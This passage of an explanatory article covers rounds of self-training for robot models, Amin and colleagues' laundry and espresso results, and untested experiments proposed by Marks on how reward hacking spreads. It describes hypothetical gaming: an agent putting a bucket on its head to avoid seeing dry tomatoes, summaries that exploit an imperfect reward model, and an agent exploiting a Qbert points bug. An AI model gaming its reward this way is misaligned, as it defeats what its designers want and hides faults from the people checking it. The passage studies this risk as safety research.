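3. The program labels each action positive or negative, depending on whether its advantage passes a threshold. It always labels the expert's corrections positive.
4. The robot's model learns to produce both kinds of action when given the matching label. In the next round, the robot asks for positive actions only.

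Suppose a model is conditioned one step at a time, and half the actions in the data are positive. Conditioning on a positive action can at most double an action's probability at each step, but over 20 steps, this can make a sequence up to about a million times more likely.

Amin and colleagues took two precautions that resemble Marks's safeguard. They kept all the demonstrations in the training data, along with every later attempt. They also began each round from the original pre-trained model instead of the latest one, which they found helped avoid drift. The human share of the data still shrinks as the robot's own attempts accumulate. They also avoided strong classifier-free guidance, which they say can push actions to the edge of the model's learned range and make the robot's movements aggressive.

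Practice with the method more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts raised the hourly rate by 50%. Assembling boxes took more data. Its hourly rate fell after the first round, then reached twice its starting level after the second.

Another test shows how fast a behavior can change. The robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down, so the researchers counted only shirts with the collar up as successes. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no corrections from an expert, it succeeded 97% of the time. The robot had presumably already gotten the collar right on some attempts, so this was much easier to teach than a one-in-a-million plan. But if a faulty reward had favored an equally common habit, the same two rounds could probably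 have made the robot do it almost every time.

These results provide little evidence about whether repeated training leads to reward hacking. There were only a few rounds of training, and the reward was close to what the designers wanted because people judged the attempts on several measures of quality. The success rate and the hourly rate both depend on those people's labels, so neither would reveal a bad habit the labelers missed.

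Updating a model in rounds does give people a natural time to check it. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, points out that developers can test a robot independently between updates, and recommends reporting safety incidents and human interventions as well as success rates.

### Tests that nobody seems to have run

Marks proposed experiments that would measure the spread of bad behavior directly. In one, an agent learns from recordings of people behaving well in small grid worlds with known loopholes. For example, a robot that should water tomatoes can put a bucket on its head so that it sees no dry ones. Researchers would check that the agent behaves well after this training, then let it practice and note when it first uses the bucket. They would also note whether it starts by wearing the bucket for part of an episode, which would give people time to react, or soon wears it all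 the time.

He also suggested training a model to write summaries that score well with a fixed, imperfect reward model, and measuring how quickly it starts writing summaries that people dislike. Another test would use the Atari game Qbert, which has a bug that gives unlimited points, to see whether an agent that learns from its own play finds the bug later than an ordinary reinforcement learner. He wanted researchers to compare each agent with one trained under a KL penalty, and to run the online decision transformer for much longer to see how far it can surpass its recordings.

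No results from these experiments appear to have been published. They would be inexpensive by current standards. Varying the share of human data in the tomato world would show whether use of the bucket stops spreading when that share passes 1 − q.
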